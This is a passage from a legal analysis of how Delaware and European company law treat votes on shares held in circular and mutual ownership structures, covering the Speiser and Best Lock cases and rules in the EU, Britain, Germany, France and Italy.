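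On the facts alleged, Speiser controlled Health-Chem and was therefore responsible for its failure to have Medallion convert the preferred stock. Allen could see no benefit to Health-Chem in leaving the stock unconverted. The only effect was to stop the public shareholders from electing a board that Speiser opposed. Allen thought it irrelevant whether Speiser was a better judge of managers than those shareholders, because Health-Chem's charter gave each common share an equal vote. Shareholders who want one person to have lasting control can agree to it openly.

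If Baker proved the claim, the court could order Health-Chem to convert. Health-Chem would then hold 95% of the votes in Health Med, and section 160(c) would bar the 42% stake from being voted, even on Speiser's reading.

This check matters most when an issuer's stake in the holder carries just under half of the votes. In *Best Lock*, for example, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim that directors had breached their duties by selling enough shares to bring a majority holding down to 49.5%. But a breach of duty is harder to prove than a majority holding, which requires only a count. The challenger needs evidence about who made a decision and what the company gained from it, and the directors may have a legitimate explanation.

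The legislature has since given directors more protection against claims for breach of duty. Open States' *SB 21* (2025) summarizes an act that amended section 144 to create safe harbors for certain acts and transactions in which directors, officers or controlling stockholders have a personal interest. One way to qualify is approval by a majority of the disinterested directors. A board in Health-Chem's position might try to protect a decision to leave preferred stock unconverted this way, and a challenger could answer that doing nothing is neither an act nor a transaction. The amendment does not restore a vote that section 160(c) takes away, so Allen's reading of "belonging to" is more useful to a challenger now than it was in 1987, when the claim for breach of duty led to the same result.

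### Challenging a vote

Inspectors of election, whom listed companies must appoint before a meeting, are usually the first to deal with a disputed block of shares. Section 231 generally limits them to the proxies, the ballots and the company's regular books and records when they decide which votes are valid. The stock ledger may show that a holder owns 42% of the shares, but it need not show who owns the holder. Inspectors may therefore count a vote that the law forbids, and their certificate does not settle whether the holder was entitled to cast it.

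The Court of Chancery decides that question. Under section 225, any stockholder or director, or an officer whose own position is in dispute, may ask the court to decide whether an election of directors was valid. The court can demand the company's records and order a new election. For votes on other matters, such as a charter amendment, any stockholder or the company itself may apply. In a case about an election, section 227 lets the court decide whether people who claim to own stock may vote it. Baker asked for his declaration before Health Med had voted, so a challenger does not always have to wait until the votes are counted.

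Stockholders can gather some of the evidence before the meeting. Under section 219, they can inspect a list of the registered holders for ten days beforehand, although a subsidiary that holds its shares through a broker may not appear under its own name. Under section 220, a stockholder with a proper purpose can demand the company's annual financial statements for the past three years. If the company has recorded another company's holding as its own treasury shares, *Speiser* makes it hard for the directors to argue that the shares belong to someone else. The company has five business days to respond before the stockholder can go to court, so a demand made after the list opens may come too late for the meeting.

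Who brings the case also matters. Baker had helped build the structure he was attacking and had benefited from it for years, and Speiser argued that this barred him from challenging it. Several public shareholders asked to join the case on Baker's side. Allen expected to let them in, because a defense based on Baker's conduct would not work against people who had taken no part in it.

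## Loops in which every company is majority-owned by another

Section 160(c) is harder to apply when every company in an ownership loop is majority-owned by another company in the loop, because each is then both a parent and a subsidiary.

### Two companies that own each other

Suppose A and B are Delaware corporations, A owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of A. Outside holders own the other 40% of each. The control test counts only shares "entitled to vote", so whether A may vote its shares in B depends on whether B may vote its shares in A, and the reverse is also true. That leaves four possible answers. (The reasoning here and in the three-company example below applies the section's wording directly and does not come from a court or a commentator.)

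| Which 60% blocks vote | What follows from the section's wording | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Each company has a majority of the votes in the other, so neither block may vote | No |
| Neither | Neither company has any votes in the other, so nothing suspends either block | No |
| Only A's shares in B | A has a majority of the votes in B, so B's shares in A may not vote. B has no votes in A, so A's shares in B may | Yes |
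| Only B's shares in A | B has a majority of the votes in A, so A's shares in B may not vote. A has no votes in B, so B's shares in A may | Yes |

The two consistent answers give control to different groups, and the section's wording gives no reason to prefer either. If A's shares in B vote, A's outside holders elect A's board, which chooses B's. They can usually remove A's board too, since the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* generally lets a majority of the shares entitled to vote remove directors with or without cause. If B's shares in A vote instead, B's outside holders control both companies.

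The question has only one answer if section 160(c) governs just one of the two blocks. If B were a Bermuda company, Bermuda law would let A vote its 60% of B. A would then have a majority of the votes in B, so Delaware law would suspend B's votes in A. The result would be the same if B were a limited liability company, because section 160(c) suspends votes on a corporation's stock and so would not affect A's votes in B.

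### Three companies in a ring

Suppose that A owns 60% of B, B owns 60% of C, and C owns 60% of A. No company directly owns shares in its own majority owner, so whether any company loses its vote depends on the words "directly or indirectly". A has an indirect majority in C only if A can vote its shares in B and B can vote its shares in C. If both can, C may not vote its shares in A. By the same reasoning, each company in the loop loses its vote if and only if the other two can both vote.

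The three blocks of shares cannot all vote, because any two voting blocks suspend the third. Two or more blocks cannot be suspended either, because a block loses its vote only when both of the others are voting. Exactly one block must therefore lose its vote. It can be any of the three, so there are three consistent outcomes. A longer ring has as many consistent outcomes as it has companies.

When the votes on one block of shares are suspended, the company that issued those shares controls the others in the loop. If C may not vote its shares in A, A's outside holders elect A's board, A chooses B's board, and B chooses C's. Since only 40% of A's shares can vote, anyone who holds just over 20% of A's total shares controls all three companies.

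Between 1967 and 1970, the majority test covered only direct holdings, so it would not have suspended the voting rights of any of these blocks. Each company would have voted its shares, and the three boards could have kept one another in office.

### The Best Lock ring

In *Best Lock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a loop of three companies, each majority-owned by another. Chancellor Chandler wrote that the court was deciding for the first time which shares may vote in such a structure. His full opinion, which takes its facts from the complaint, is on FindLaw as *In re Best Lock Corporation Shareholder Litigation*.

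The structure began as an ordinary chain. Frank Best invented a lock system and in 1920 formed Frank E. Best, Inc. (FEB) to sell it. To raise money without losing control, he formed Best Universal Lock Company (BUL) as a subsidiary of FEB in 1924 and sold a minority of its shares to the public. In 1928 he did the same with Best Lock Corporation (BLC), a subsidiary of BUL. By the 1990s BLC made the locks, and FEB and BUL only held shares. FEB owned about 78% of BUL, and BUL owned about 79% of BLC.

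His grandson Russell Best took control of FEB in 1994 with a loan from BLC. Over the next two years BLC paid for a buyout of his relatives and bought at least 146,049 FEB shares from the public. Some of the relatives' shares went into a partnership. When the partners dissolved it on 25 August 1997, BLC's part of the shares raised its stake in FEB to about 54%, completing the loop of majority ownership.

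BLC then sold 23,000 FEB shares to WEBCO, a company owned by Russell Best and his wife Mariea. The sale reduced BLC's stake in FEB to 49.5%. The Bests were the only directors of all three lock companies. In March 1998 they merged the companies into WEBCO and paid the public shareholders in cash.

The minority shareholders argued that all three blocks had lost their votes while the ring was closed. The public owned only about 14% of BUL and 20% of BLC, but under this theory it held most of the shares that could still vote. It would have controlled both companies until the sale to WEBCO broke the ring and returned control to the Bests.

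Chandler rejected the theory. FEB had a majority in BUL, which had a majority in BLC, so BLC could not vote its FEB shares. BLC therefore never had a majority of the shares entitled to vote in FEB, however many FEB shares it owned, and FEB and BUL could still vote their shares in BUL and BLC, respectively. He also noted that the shareholders counted inconsistently, using only shares that could vote to measure the public's power in BUL and BLC but all issued shares to measure BLC's stake in FEB.

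### Why FEB came out on top

The wording rules out the shareholders' theory, but it does not by itself explain why BLC's block, rather than one of the others, should be the one to lose its vote. Three answers were consistent:

| Block that loses its vote | Company on top | Who elects that company's board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLC's 54% of FEB | FEB | Holders of the other 46%, mainly Russell Best |
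| FEB's 78% of BUL | BUL | Mainly the public, with about 14% of the shares |
| BUL's 79% of BLC | BLC | Mainly the public, with about 20% of the shares |

Chandler starts his reading of the text by assuming that FEB could vote its shares in BUL and that BUL could vote its shares in BLC. If he had started by assuming that BLC could vote its 54% of FEB, the same reasoning would have led him to conclude that BUL could not vote its shares in BLC and that BLC was at the top of the chain of control.

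Chandler's arguments from the statute's purpose support the choice better. He said the purpose was to stop directors from using a company's assets to buy votes for themselves, and suspending BLC's votes in FEB achieved that. Suspending the other blocks as well would have taken control of BUL, FEB's only asset, away from FEB's investors. It would also have given control of BUL and BLC to people who had paid for less than about a fifth of the shares. Chandler made these arguments against the theory that all three blocks lost their votes, but they also count against the last two rows of the table, where FEB's investors lose control of the lock business.

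They help less when the companies have no such history. If A and B each own 60% of the other, each has outside investors who would lose control if the other were treated as the parent. A judge could then ask which company bought its stake later, and whether its directors did so to protect themselves. In *Best Lock*, both questions point to BLC's stake, which dates from the 1990s, while the other two stakes date from the 1920s. Chandler did not rely on the dates, so using this approach would extend his decision.

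### How 28% of the shares became 61% of the votes

With BLC's 54% suspended, about 46 of every 100 FEB shares could vote. Russell Best owned or controlled about 28 of them, or 61%, and other shareholders held the remaining 18. He therefore controlled FEB, and through it BUL and BLC, with less than a third of FEB's equity. Chandler accepted this as the correct result under the section.

The control test barred BLC's managers from voting the FEB shares that they had bought with BLC's money, but the purchases still helped Russell Best. Every share that BLC bought from an outside holder removed a vote that could have gone against him. When a loop holds a fraction *f* of the top company's shares, an insider can control that company with just over (1 − *f*)/2 of its shares, which is 23% when *f* is 54% and 5% when *f* is 90%.

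Chandler gave a starker example in a footnote. A director owns 25% of a public company and has its 90%-owned subsidiary buy 51% of the company's shares. Only the other 49% can still vote, so the director now has a majority, 25 votes out of 49, without personally buying any more shares. Chandler thought the section required this result, but that the director might well have breached the duty of loyalty.

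The sale to WEBCO also increased Russell Best's voting power. Section 160(c) suspends voting rights based on who holds the shares, so the 23,000 shares could be voted again as soon as BLC sold them. Using the opinion's rounded figures, the Bests' side went from 28 votes out of 46 to about 32.5 out of 50.5, or 64%.

If BLC had instead sold its whole 54% to an outsider, every FEB share could have voted, and the buyer would have controlled FEB, BUL and BLC. The stake was therefore very valuable to any outside buyer, even though BLC could not vote the shares itself. Chandler pointed to this when he explained why selling part of the stake to the Bests, at a modest premium, might have been disloyal.

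### Shares held through the partnership

Chandler left undecided one question about control, which was whether BLC owned the FEB shares held by the partnership that bought out the relatives. The partners were BLC, WEBCO and Russell Best. BLC paid cash for 87% of the equity, but WEBCO and Russell Best held all the votes. Russell Best paid for his interest by having BLC release collateral he had given for his earlier loan. The minority shareholders argued that the shares belonged to BLC because it had supplied most of the money. The defendants replied that BLC could neither vote in the partnership nor force it to dissolve.

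The shareholders raised the point to show that BLC had passed 50% of FEB as early as February 1995. The date no longer mattered once Chandler held that BLC could not vote any FEB shares.

The question could still matter a great deal in another case, because shares that belong to a subsidiary cannot vote. In 1995 Russell Best controlled about 54% of FEB, 25% directly and 29% through the partnership. If the partnership's shares had lost their votes, he would have held 25 of every 71 remaining votes, or about 35%. He could have regained a majority only as BLC's purchases reduced the number of other shares that could vote.

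The legislature's 2021 clause on partnerships and other entities would probably not have covered these shares, because FEB had no votes in the partnership, even through BLC, and Russell Best controlled it through his own interest and WEBCO's. A challenger would have a stronger argument in Allen's view in *Speiser* that shares may belong to an issuer whose capital paid for them. But Health-Chem had a 95% interest in the company that held its shares, whereas FEB's economic interest in the partnership was little more than half, because FEB owned only part of BUL, which owned only part of BLC.

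### The claims that survived

Chandler dismissed the claims that the sale to WEBCO had taken control from the public and that disclosure had been inadequate, but he let the claims for breach of duty over the sale and the mergers go ahead. The Bests had used neither an independent committee of directors nor a vote of the minority shareholders, so they had to prove that both the sale and the mergers were entirely fair. Shareholders who had accepted the cash could also sue, because the mergers had already taken away their shares and left them with no real choice.

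A controller in Russell Best's position would now seek protection under section 144 of the Delaware Code. The section defines a controlling stockholder partly by the share of votes that can be cast, so his 28% of the equity would qualify. A sale like the one to WEBCO is safe from claims for breach of duty if a committee of at least two disinterested directors properly approves it, or if disinterested stockholders do. A merger that cashes out the public needs both approvals. Without the required approval, the controller has to rely on the deal being fair. The Bests had no disinterested directors, so they would have had to appoint some first.

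Anyone challenging an ownership loop can use an exception in section 144, under which the safe harbors do not limit a court's power, when considering an injunction, to review devices meant to prevent a change of control or of the board. A shareholder who learns that a subsidiary is buying its parent's shares should therefore consider suing before the purchases are complete, since a later claim for damages may fail.

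### When no outside holder remains

In *Best Lock*, suspending BLC's votes left other FEB shareholders to elect FEB's board. A fully closed loop, in which A owns all of B's shares and B owns all of A's, has no other shareholders. If A is treated as the parent, B may not vote its shares in A, so nobody can elect A's board. A's directors can still choose B's board by voting the shares A owns in B. If the *Best Lock* plaintiffs had been right, nobody could vote any shares in either company.

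A's directors would still stay in office. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, a director serves until a successor is elected and qualified, or until the director resigns or is removed. Stockholders can remove a director only with a majority of the shares "then entitled to vote", and A has no such shares. Directors must be natural persons, so each will eventually die or retire, but section 223 lets the remaining directors fill vacancies, even if only one remains, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, so the board could go on replacing its own members indefinitely.

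Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, missing an annual meeting does not dissolve a company. The Court of Chancery can order a meeting if it is more than 30 days late, or if no date was set and 13 months have passed since the last one, but only when a stockholder or director applies. A's only stockholder is B, and A's directors choose the people who run B. A director of A who had fallen out with the others could apply, but nobody could vote at the meeting. The court may make other appropriate orders, so a judge might look for a way around this, though the section does not specify one.

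Section 226 lets the court appoint a custodian to run a company, but only a stockholder can apply. One ground is that stockholders are "so divided" that they have failed to elect new directors. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes such a dispute between siblings. Two of a company's four directors failed to win re-election but stayed on because nobody had replaced them, and the two who had won asked for a custodian.

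In the closed loop, B would have to make the request, against the wishes of the people who control it. It would also struggle to show that A's stockholders were divided, since B is the only stockholder. The other grounds are a board deadlock that threatens the business with irreparable injury, and a company that has abandoned its business. Neither applies when a united board is running a working company.

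The court can also remove a director who has been convicted of a felony connected with the job or found liable for disloyalty, if the director acted in bad faith and removal is needed to prevent irreparable harm. But under section 225(c), only the company, or a stockholder acting on its behalf, can apply. None of these sections lets anyone apply as a creditor, employee or regulator.

A single outside share could change the outcome. Suppose A still owns all of B, but B owns only 999 of A's 1,000 shares and an outside holder owns the other one. If A is treated as the parent, the outside holder has the only vote in A. If a meeting were overdue, she could ask the court to order one. Her share would be a quorum, and she could elect a new board that would control both companies. If B is treated as the parent, nobody can vote in B, and B's directors outvote her in A by 999 to one. The section's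 wording allows either answer. Chandler's account of its purpose favors treating A as the parent, because otherwise the directors could use shares bought with company money to defeat the only real investor.

Suspending votes gives power to whoever can still vote, even a holder of one share in a thousand, but it does not itself remove the board. If the directors have bought out every outside shareholder, the suspension gives nobody the power to replace them.

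## European rules on holding a parent's shares and on mutual holdings

Delaware's voting ban takes effect only once a subsidiary holds its parent's shares, while European company law limits whether the subsidiary may hold them at all, in order to protect creditors. Several countries also restrict companies that own large stakes in each other when neither controls the other.

### Two companies that pay each other

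Suppose companies A and B each have 100 in cash and 60 in debts, which leaves 40 of equity. Each issues new shares to the other for 100, so the payments cancel out.

| | A before | A after | Both before | Both after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Shares in the other company | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Gross assets | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Debts | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
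| Equity in the accounts | 40 | 140 | 80 | 280 |

Gross assets have risen by 200, but the only cash available to creditors is still the original 200. If each company then loses 50 in trading, A has 50 in cash, debts of 60 and a stake in a company that is equally short of money. A's accounts still show assets of 150 until someone writes down the shares. Both companies are insolvent, and the creditors of each recover 50 of the 60 they are owed.

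The same trick works when companies are formed. Fest's lecture slides on German group law, *Grundbegriffe des Konzernrechts* (2026), give the example of a founder who sets up two stock corporations with €50,000 of capital each, the legal minimum. He pays €25,000 into each, and each pays €25,000 for half of the other's shares. The companies pay each other with the founder's money, so each really has only €25,000. By repeating the exchange in later share issues, they could raise their stated capital as often as they liked without receiving any new money. Fest notes that German law may prevent this because it restricts payments by a company to its own shareholders, and each company is a shareholder of the other.

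### What the EU Directive requires

The European Union's rules on capital maintenance are in *Directive (EU) 2017/1132*, which member states must implement through their own company law. Articles 59 to 67 cover a public limited company's dealings in its own shares.

Article 59 forbids a company to subscribe for its own new shares. Article 60 lets member states allow it to buy existing ones, on three conditions. The shareholders must authorize the purchase in advance, for no more than five years, and set the maximum number of shares and the range of prices. The shares must be fully paid up. The purchase must not reduce the company's net assets below its subscribed capital plus any reserves that it may not distribute, so in effect the company may spend only money that it could have paid out to shareholders.

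A member state may also cap the holding, but the cap cannot be lower than 10% of the subscribed capital. The Directive itself sets no cap, so a very profitable company in a country without a cap could lawfully buy far more than 10%.

Article 63 suspends the votes on these shares "in any event". If the company lists the shares as an asset, it must also record a reserve of the same amount that it cannot distribute, so the shares do not increase the profits available for dividends.

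A company that buys shares in breach of the rules must sell them within a year. It has up to three years to sell shares from some purchases that a member state may exempt from the usual conditions, such as shares acquired with another company's whole business or in a court-ordered sale to collect a debt. It need not sell those shares if its total holding is 10% or less. If it misses a deadline, it must cancel the shares.

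Article 67 extends these rules to subsidiaries, meaning companies in which a public company directly or indirectly holds a majority of the votes or can exercise a "dominant influence". If a subsidiary subscribes for, buys or holds its parent's shares, the law treats the parent as having done so itself. The subsidiary may be foreign, as long as its legal form is comparable to the European ones. The rule dates from a 1992 amendment, reproduced on Lexploria, whose preamble allowed a transition period to avoid disturbing a member state's financial market. Better Regulation's *Subscription, acquisition or holding of shares by a company* (2017) shows no change to Article 67 since July 2017.

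If the companies in the example above issue their new shares at book value and A pays first, A's 100 buys 100 of B's 140 of equity, or 71%. Article 67 then treats B's payment for A's shares as A subscribing for its own shares, which Article 59 forbids. But if each company had started with equity of 300, the same 100 would have bought only 25%. If that stake gave neither company a dominant influence, Article 67 would not apply, even though gross assets would still rise by 200 and the creditors would still gain nothing. The Directive leaves mutual holdings to national law when neither company controls the other.

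### What member states may relax

Member states have considerable freedom in how they apply Article 67, so a court cannot decide a case from the Directive alone.

- They may define dominant influence narrowly. The definition must cover a public company that is a shareholder in the other company and can appoint or dismiss most of its board, or that has sole control of most of its votes under an agreement with other shareholders. Nothing else is compulsory.
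- Where control is only indirect, they may suspend the votes and leave out the limits on buying and holding.
- They may let a company keep shares that it acquired before it came under the issuer's control. The votes are still suspended, and the shares still count in the test of net assets.
- They may exempt shares held on behalf of an outsider, and shares held by a regulated securities dealer in the course of its business. The Directive does not require them to suspend these votes.
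- Instead of requiring a sale or cancellation, they may suspend the votes and make the public company's directors buy the shares themselves, at the price the subsidiary paid. Directors escape only by proving that the public company played no part in the purchase.

Member states may also let a board buy the company's shares without prior authorization if necessary to prevent "serious and imminent harm" to the company. A board facing a hostile bid might try to rely on this exception. The purchase could stop the bidder from acquiring those shares, but it would not give the directors any votes.

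### Britain's ban on membership

In Britain, the courts established the rule of capital maintenance. In *Trevor v. Whitworth* (1887), a company bought a shareholder's shares but went into liquidation before paying the full price, and the shareholder's executors claimed the rest. The House of Lords held that the company had no power to buy its own shares, even though its articles allowed it. The judges reasoned that creditors accept the risk that a company will lose its capital in business, but are entitled to assume that it will not return capital to shareholders except through the procedure Parliament provided.

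A company could have avoided that ruling by giving a subsidiary the money to buy the shares. Parliament banned this in 1948, and the ban is now in section 136 of the *Companies Act 2006*. A subsidiary cannot be a member (registered shareholder) of its holding company, and any issue or transfer of the holding company's shares to it is void. Ireland, still an EU member, has the same ban in section 113 of its *Companies Act 2014* (Revised Acts, 2014).

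In Delaware, a subsidiary can own its parent's shares, but nobody may vote them until it sells. In Britain, the transfer to the subsidiary is void, so the seller should remain the shareholder and keep the vote. A British court that finds a subsidiary on the register therefore has to determine who held the shares before.

Section 137, as reproduced by Better Regulation, lets a subsidiary keep shares in its parent that it acquired when the ban on such holdings did not apply to it. This usually happens through a takeover. For example, if B owns 12% of A and A then buys B, B may keep its shares but cannot vote them for as long as the ban would otherwise apply.

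Under section 138 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a subsidiary may also hold the shares as a trustee, or as the personal representative of someone who has died. The exception for trustees does not apply if the parent or one of its subsidiaries has a beneficial interest in the trust, so it would not have covered the trustees in *Ex parte Holmes*, who held stock for the company. A security interest that a parent takes in the ordinary course of a lending business does not count as a beneficial interest. Section 141 also exempts authorized securities dealers.

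The ban depends on the definition of a subsidiary, which can produce odd results. A company is a subsidiary if its parent holds a majority of the votes, or if the parent is a member of it and either has the right to appoint most of the board or controls most of the votes by agreement with other members. In *Enviroco v. Farstad* (2011), the UK Supreme Court took "member" literally and accepted that the result was unexpected. A parent had pledged its shares in a company to a bank, whose nominee replaced it on the register, so the company was no longer its subsidiary. CMS's *Registration of share pledge affected group structure*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that the ruling carries over to the 2006 Act. If a parent controls a company through an agreement or a right of appointment, pledging its shares in that company might therefore take the company outside section 136 and its ban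 on holding the parent's shares. Anyone challenging such a holding would need to check whose name is on the company's register of members.

British company law has no reciprocal-holding test. If two companies each own 30% of the other and neither is a subsidiary, both may vote.

### How Germany treats control in both directions

Germany's *Stock Corporation Act* (1965) has rules for both controlled companies and mutual holdings. The legal database operator juris publishes an English translation.

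Section 71d lets a controlled or majority-owned company buy and hold its parent's shares only where the parent could have bought them itself. The main way to meet this condition is for the parent's shareholders to authorize purchases of up to 10% of the capital, and shares held by parent and subsidiary count together toward that limit. Section 71b removes every right, including dividends, from shares the parent holds in itself, and section 71d applies the same rule to shares the subsidiary holds in the parent.

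Unlike in Britain, a purchase that breaks the limits still transfers ownership, though the sale contract is void. The subsidiary must sell the shares within a year. If the purchase was lawful but the combined holding exceeds 10%, the excess must be sold within three years. The parent may also demand the shares from the subsidiary but must pay for them.

When two companies each own 60% of the other, section 19(3) of the Act treats each as both controlling and controlled. Neither may therefore vote its shares in the other, and outside holders elect both companies' shareholder representatives. Delaware's circular problem does not arise because, under section 16, owning a majority of the shares is enough, whether or not the holder may vote them.

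The result should be the same for three companies in a ring, each owning 60% of the next. Section 16(4) credits each company with the shares that its controlled companies own, so each indirectly holds a majority of the company that owns most of it. All three 60% stakes therefore lose their votes. The minority shareholders in *Best Lock* asked for that result, and the Delaware court refused it.

These rules protect only companies whose capital is divided into stock, such as the *Aktiengesellschaft* (AG), the usual form for a listed company, and not the private limited company (GmbH). Fest gives an example of two GmbHs that each own 65% of the other. G, the only managing director of the first, casts its votes to make himself the only managing director of the second. He then casts a 65% block at the shareholder meetings of both. The only limits Fest mentions are that conflict-of-interest rules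 bar certain votes and that some decisions need more than a simple majority.

### Germany's one-quarter rule

Germany's reciprocal-holding test applies when two companies each own more than a quarter of the other's shares and neither controls the other. Shares held by a company's controlled subsidiary count toward its holding. Both companies must be limited companies with their seats in Germany, so the test does not cover an AG and a French company that own 30% of each other. At least one of the two must be an AG or a partnership limited by shares. According to Fest, the prevailing view is that courts may not extend the test to ordinary partnerships.

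The one-quarter threshold reflects the power such a stake gives. Fest (2026) explains in *Konzerneingangskontrolle* that the related duties to give notice exist mainly to reveal a blocking minority, a holding of just over 25% that can defeat any decision requiring three-quarters of the votes.

Once a company learns of the mutual holding, or the other company notifies it of a stake above a quarter, section 328 lets the first company exercise rights on no more than a quarter of the other's shares. A holder of 30% can then exercise rights on only 25%. The limit covers dividends as well as votes, although the holder may still receive new shares issued out of the issuing company's reserves. Fest says the aim is to make mutual holdings above a quarter economically unattractive.

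A company is exempt from the limit if it gave notice of its stake first and did so before it knew about the other company's stake. This rewards prompt disclosure, but the exemption is hard to apply to listed companies. It depends on notices under sections 20 and 21, which do not cover shares in listed companies that fall under the Securities Trading Act. Read literally, the exemption would not be available to a holder of such shares, though a court might accept a notice under the Securities Trading Act instead.

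Missing a required notice under section 20 or 21 carries a heavier penalty than exceeding the quarter. The holder loses all rights from its shares until it gives notice, though it may recover certain payments if the failure was not deliberate. Omnilex's German text of the *Aktiengesetz (AktG)* (1965), current to February 2026, leaves section 19 unchanged but now allows these notices in text form, which is less formal than the written form required earlier.

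Section 328(3) sets a stricter rule for listed companies. A company that knows of the mutual holding may not vote any of its shares when the other company's shareholders elect the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. The exemption for the first company to give notice does not apply here, because it covers only the one-quarter limit.

One weakness of the test is that it counts shares instead of votes. The 2023 version of the Act prohibited shares with multiple votes, but the 2026 text allows them. If 5% of a company's shares carried ten votes each and the rest carried one, the holder of that 5% would have about 34% of the votes but far less than a quarter of the shares.

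Low turnout causes the other difficulty. A 30% holder outvotes everyone else combined when turnout is below 60% of the shares, and German courts have accepted that a stake below half can give control if attendance is reliably low. The rules on controlled companies then apply instead of section 328. The controlling company may use its whole 30%, while the controlled company loses all rights from its shares in the controlling company. But this kind of control depends on the votes a holder can cast, so if each company controls the other, the circular problem from Delaware could return. Attendance figures from several past meetings would help a challenger show whether turnout is reliably low.

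### The French limit of 10%

Under Article L233-29 of the French Commercial Code, a company with share capital may not own any shares in another company that owns more than 10% of it. The two may agree on how to comply. If they do not agree, the company with the smaller stake must sell all of it, and if the stakes are equal, each must reduce its own to 10% or less. A decree sets the deadline. A company may not vote the shares it has to sell. Article L233-30 applies similar limits when one of the companies has a different legal form, such as a private limited company.

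In France, Article L233-31 bars a company from voting its shares in an issuer that controls it, directly or indirectly, and excludes those shares from the quorum. French law presumes control when one company has more than 40% of the votes in another and no other shareholder has a larger share, so the rule can apply below the majority that Delaware requires.

The present control test dates from an Act of 2 August 1989 on the security and transparency of the financial market. Until then, French boards could protect themselves by placing the parent's shares with its own subsidiaries, a practice called *autocontrôle*, or self-control. An Act of 1985 had limited the votes on such shares, and the 1989 Act removed those votes.

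The reform did not require subsidiaries to give up the shares, and the shares regained their votes when a company outside the group bought them. Boards that wanted to keep their protection therefore had reason to place the shares with friendly companies that they did not control. Two such companies could each hold up to 10% of the other and vote all of those shares. A board with several friendly companies could assemble a large block while staying within the limit in each pair.

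Many large French companies relied on friendly shareholders in the 1990s. In *A Transformation in the French Model of Shareholding and Management* (2000), the economist François Morin described a network of cross-holdings with two centers, one around the bank BNP, the insurer UAP and the financial group Suez, and the other around Société Générale, Paribas and the insurer AGF. Morin linked the network's decline to the insurer AXA's takeover of UAP in the second half of the decade.

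The 1989 Act was only one reason for this pattern. In the privatizations that began in 1986, the government had already sold blocks of shares to selected groups of stable investors, known as *noyaux durs*, or hard cores. This history supports the conclusion that removing votes from subsidiaries did not prevent boards from finding allies elsewhere, but it does not establish how many of the alliances replaced votes lost in 1989.

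### The Italian rule on who came second

Italy's main rule on mutual holdings involving listed companies is Article 121 of the Consolidated Law on Finance. It limits each company's stake in the other to the threshold above which Article 120 requires investors to disclose their stakes. That threshold was 2% when the law was passed in 1998 and rose to 3% in 2016, with 5% for smaller listed companies.

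If both companies exceed the limit, only the one that exceeded it second is restricted. It may not vote the shares above the limit and must sell them within 12 months. If it doesn't, it loses the votes on its entire stake. If nobody can establish which company exceeded the limit second, both are restricted unless they agree otherwise.

For larger companies, the limit rises to 5% if the shareholder meetings of both companies approve the arrangement in advance. The rule does not apply to a company that crosses the limit through a public offer for at least 60% of the other's ordinary shares. A challenger therefore needs the dates on which each company bought its shares and the minutes of both meetings.

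Article 121 also covers some holdings that involve a third company. If an investor owns more than the limit in a listed company, neither that company nor its controller may acquire more than the limit in a listed company that the investor controls. The rule depends on control, so it does not cover a ring of independent companies.

Article 2359-bis of the Italian Civil Code restricts a subsidiary's purchases of its parent's shares and forbids the subsidiary to vote at the parent's meetings. The thresholds for mutual holdings may change, because in 2024 Parliament authorized the government to revise the Consolidated Law. A court therefore has to apply the version in force on the date of the meeting.

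### Thirty percent each way

Suppose A buys 30% of B and promptly gives notice. B, knowing this, later buys 30% of A. Each share carries one vote, neither company controls the other, and outside holders own the remaining 70% of each. Some of A's outside holders want to defeat its management, which B supports. If everyone entitled to vote does so and a simple majority decides, the challengers need these shares of the outside votes:

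| Rule that applies | Votes B may cast in A | Share of outside votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit on mutual holdings, as in Britain | 30 | More than 71.4% |
| Germany, one-quarter limit | 25 | More than 67.9% |
| Germany, electing a listed company's supervisory board | 0 | More than 50% |
| France, while B's excess shares await sale | 10 | More than 57.1% |
| Italy, with a 3% limit | 3 | More than 52.1% |

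Germany's one-quarter limit changes little by itself. The separate bar on voting in supervisory board elections fully restores the outside holders' power over those elections, but it applies only in listed companies. B may still cast 25 votes on other shareholder decisions, such as whether to approve a merger.

The rules can treat the two companies differently. If A and B are unlisted German companies, A keeps all 30 of its votes in B because it gave notice first. In Italy, A also votes its full 30% because B crossed the limit second. B's outside holders therefore still need more than 71.4% of the outside votes to defeat a management that A supports. Italian law restricts only one company's votes, but that still stops the two from exchanging favors.

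French law treats the two companies alike because their stakes are equal. If A had 31% of B instead, and they reached no agreement, B would have to sell its whole stake in A and could not vote any of it in the meantime. But the law does not require B to sell to someone neutral. If an ally of A's managers buys the shares, A's outside holders may face the same 30 votes as before.

### Rings of independent companies

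Now suppose that A owns 30% of B, B owns 30% of C, and C owns 30% of A. No two of them own shares in each other, and none controls another, so the German, French and Italian tests for mutual holdings do not cover them. Adding one company to the loop has therefore removed every restriction in the table. C may cast all 30 of its votes in A, and challengers again need more than 71.4% of the outside votes.

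In 1994, the German law professor Michael Adams argued that a rule that covers only pairs of companies misses rings of three or more. His article in the journal *Die Aktiengesellschaft* described managers as usurping shareholders' powers through rings of holdings in "Deutschland AG" (Germany Inc.), a nickname for the country's closely linked large companies.

Andres, Betzer and van den Bongard report in *Das Ende der Deutschland AG* that the insurer Allianz alone had direct or indirect stakes in 35 of Germany's 150 largest listed companies in 1998. They describe the large financial firms as the center of the network, tied to one another by mutual holdings. Allianz and the reinsurer Munich Re, for example, each owned about a quarter of the other, close to the threshold for section 19.

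During the parliament of 1990 to 1994, Germany's opposition Social Democrats introduced a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wirtschaftsrechts für mehr Transparenz und Wettbewerb*. They argued in it that weak control of managers and conflicts of interest were harming the capital market. The first remedy they listed was a ban on mutual holdings, which Germany did not adopt. In 1998 a different reform added the bar on voting in supervisory board elections in section 328(3), which still applies only to pairs of companies.

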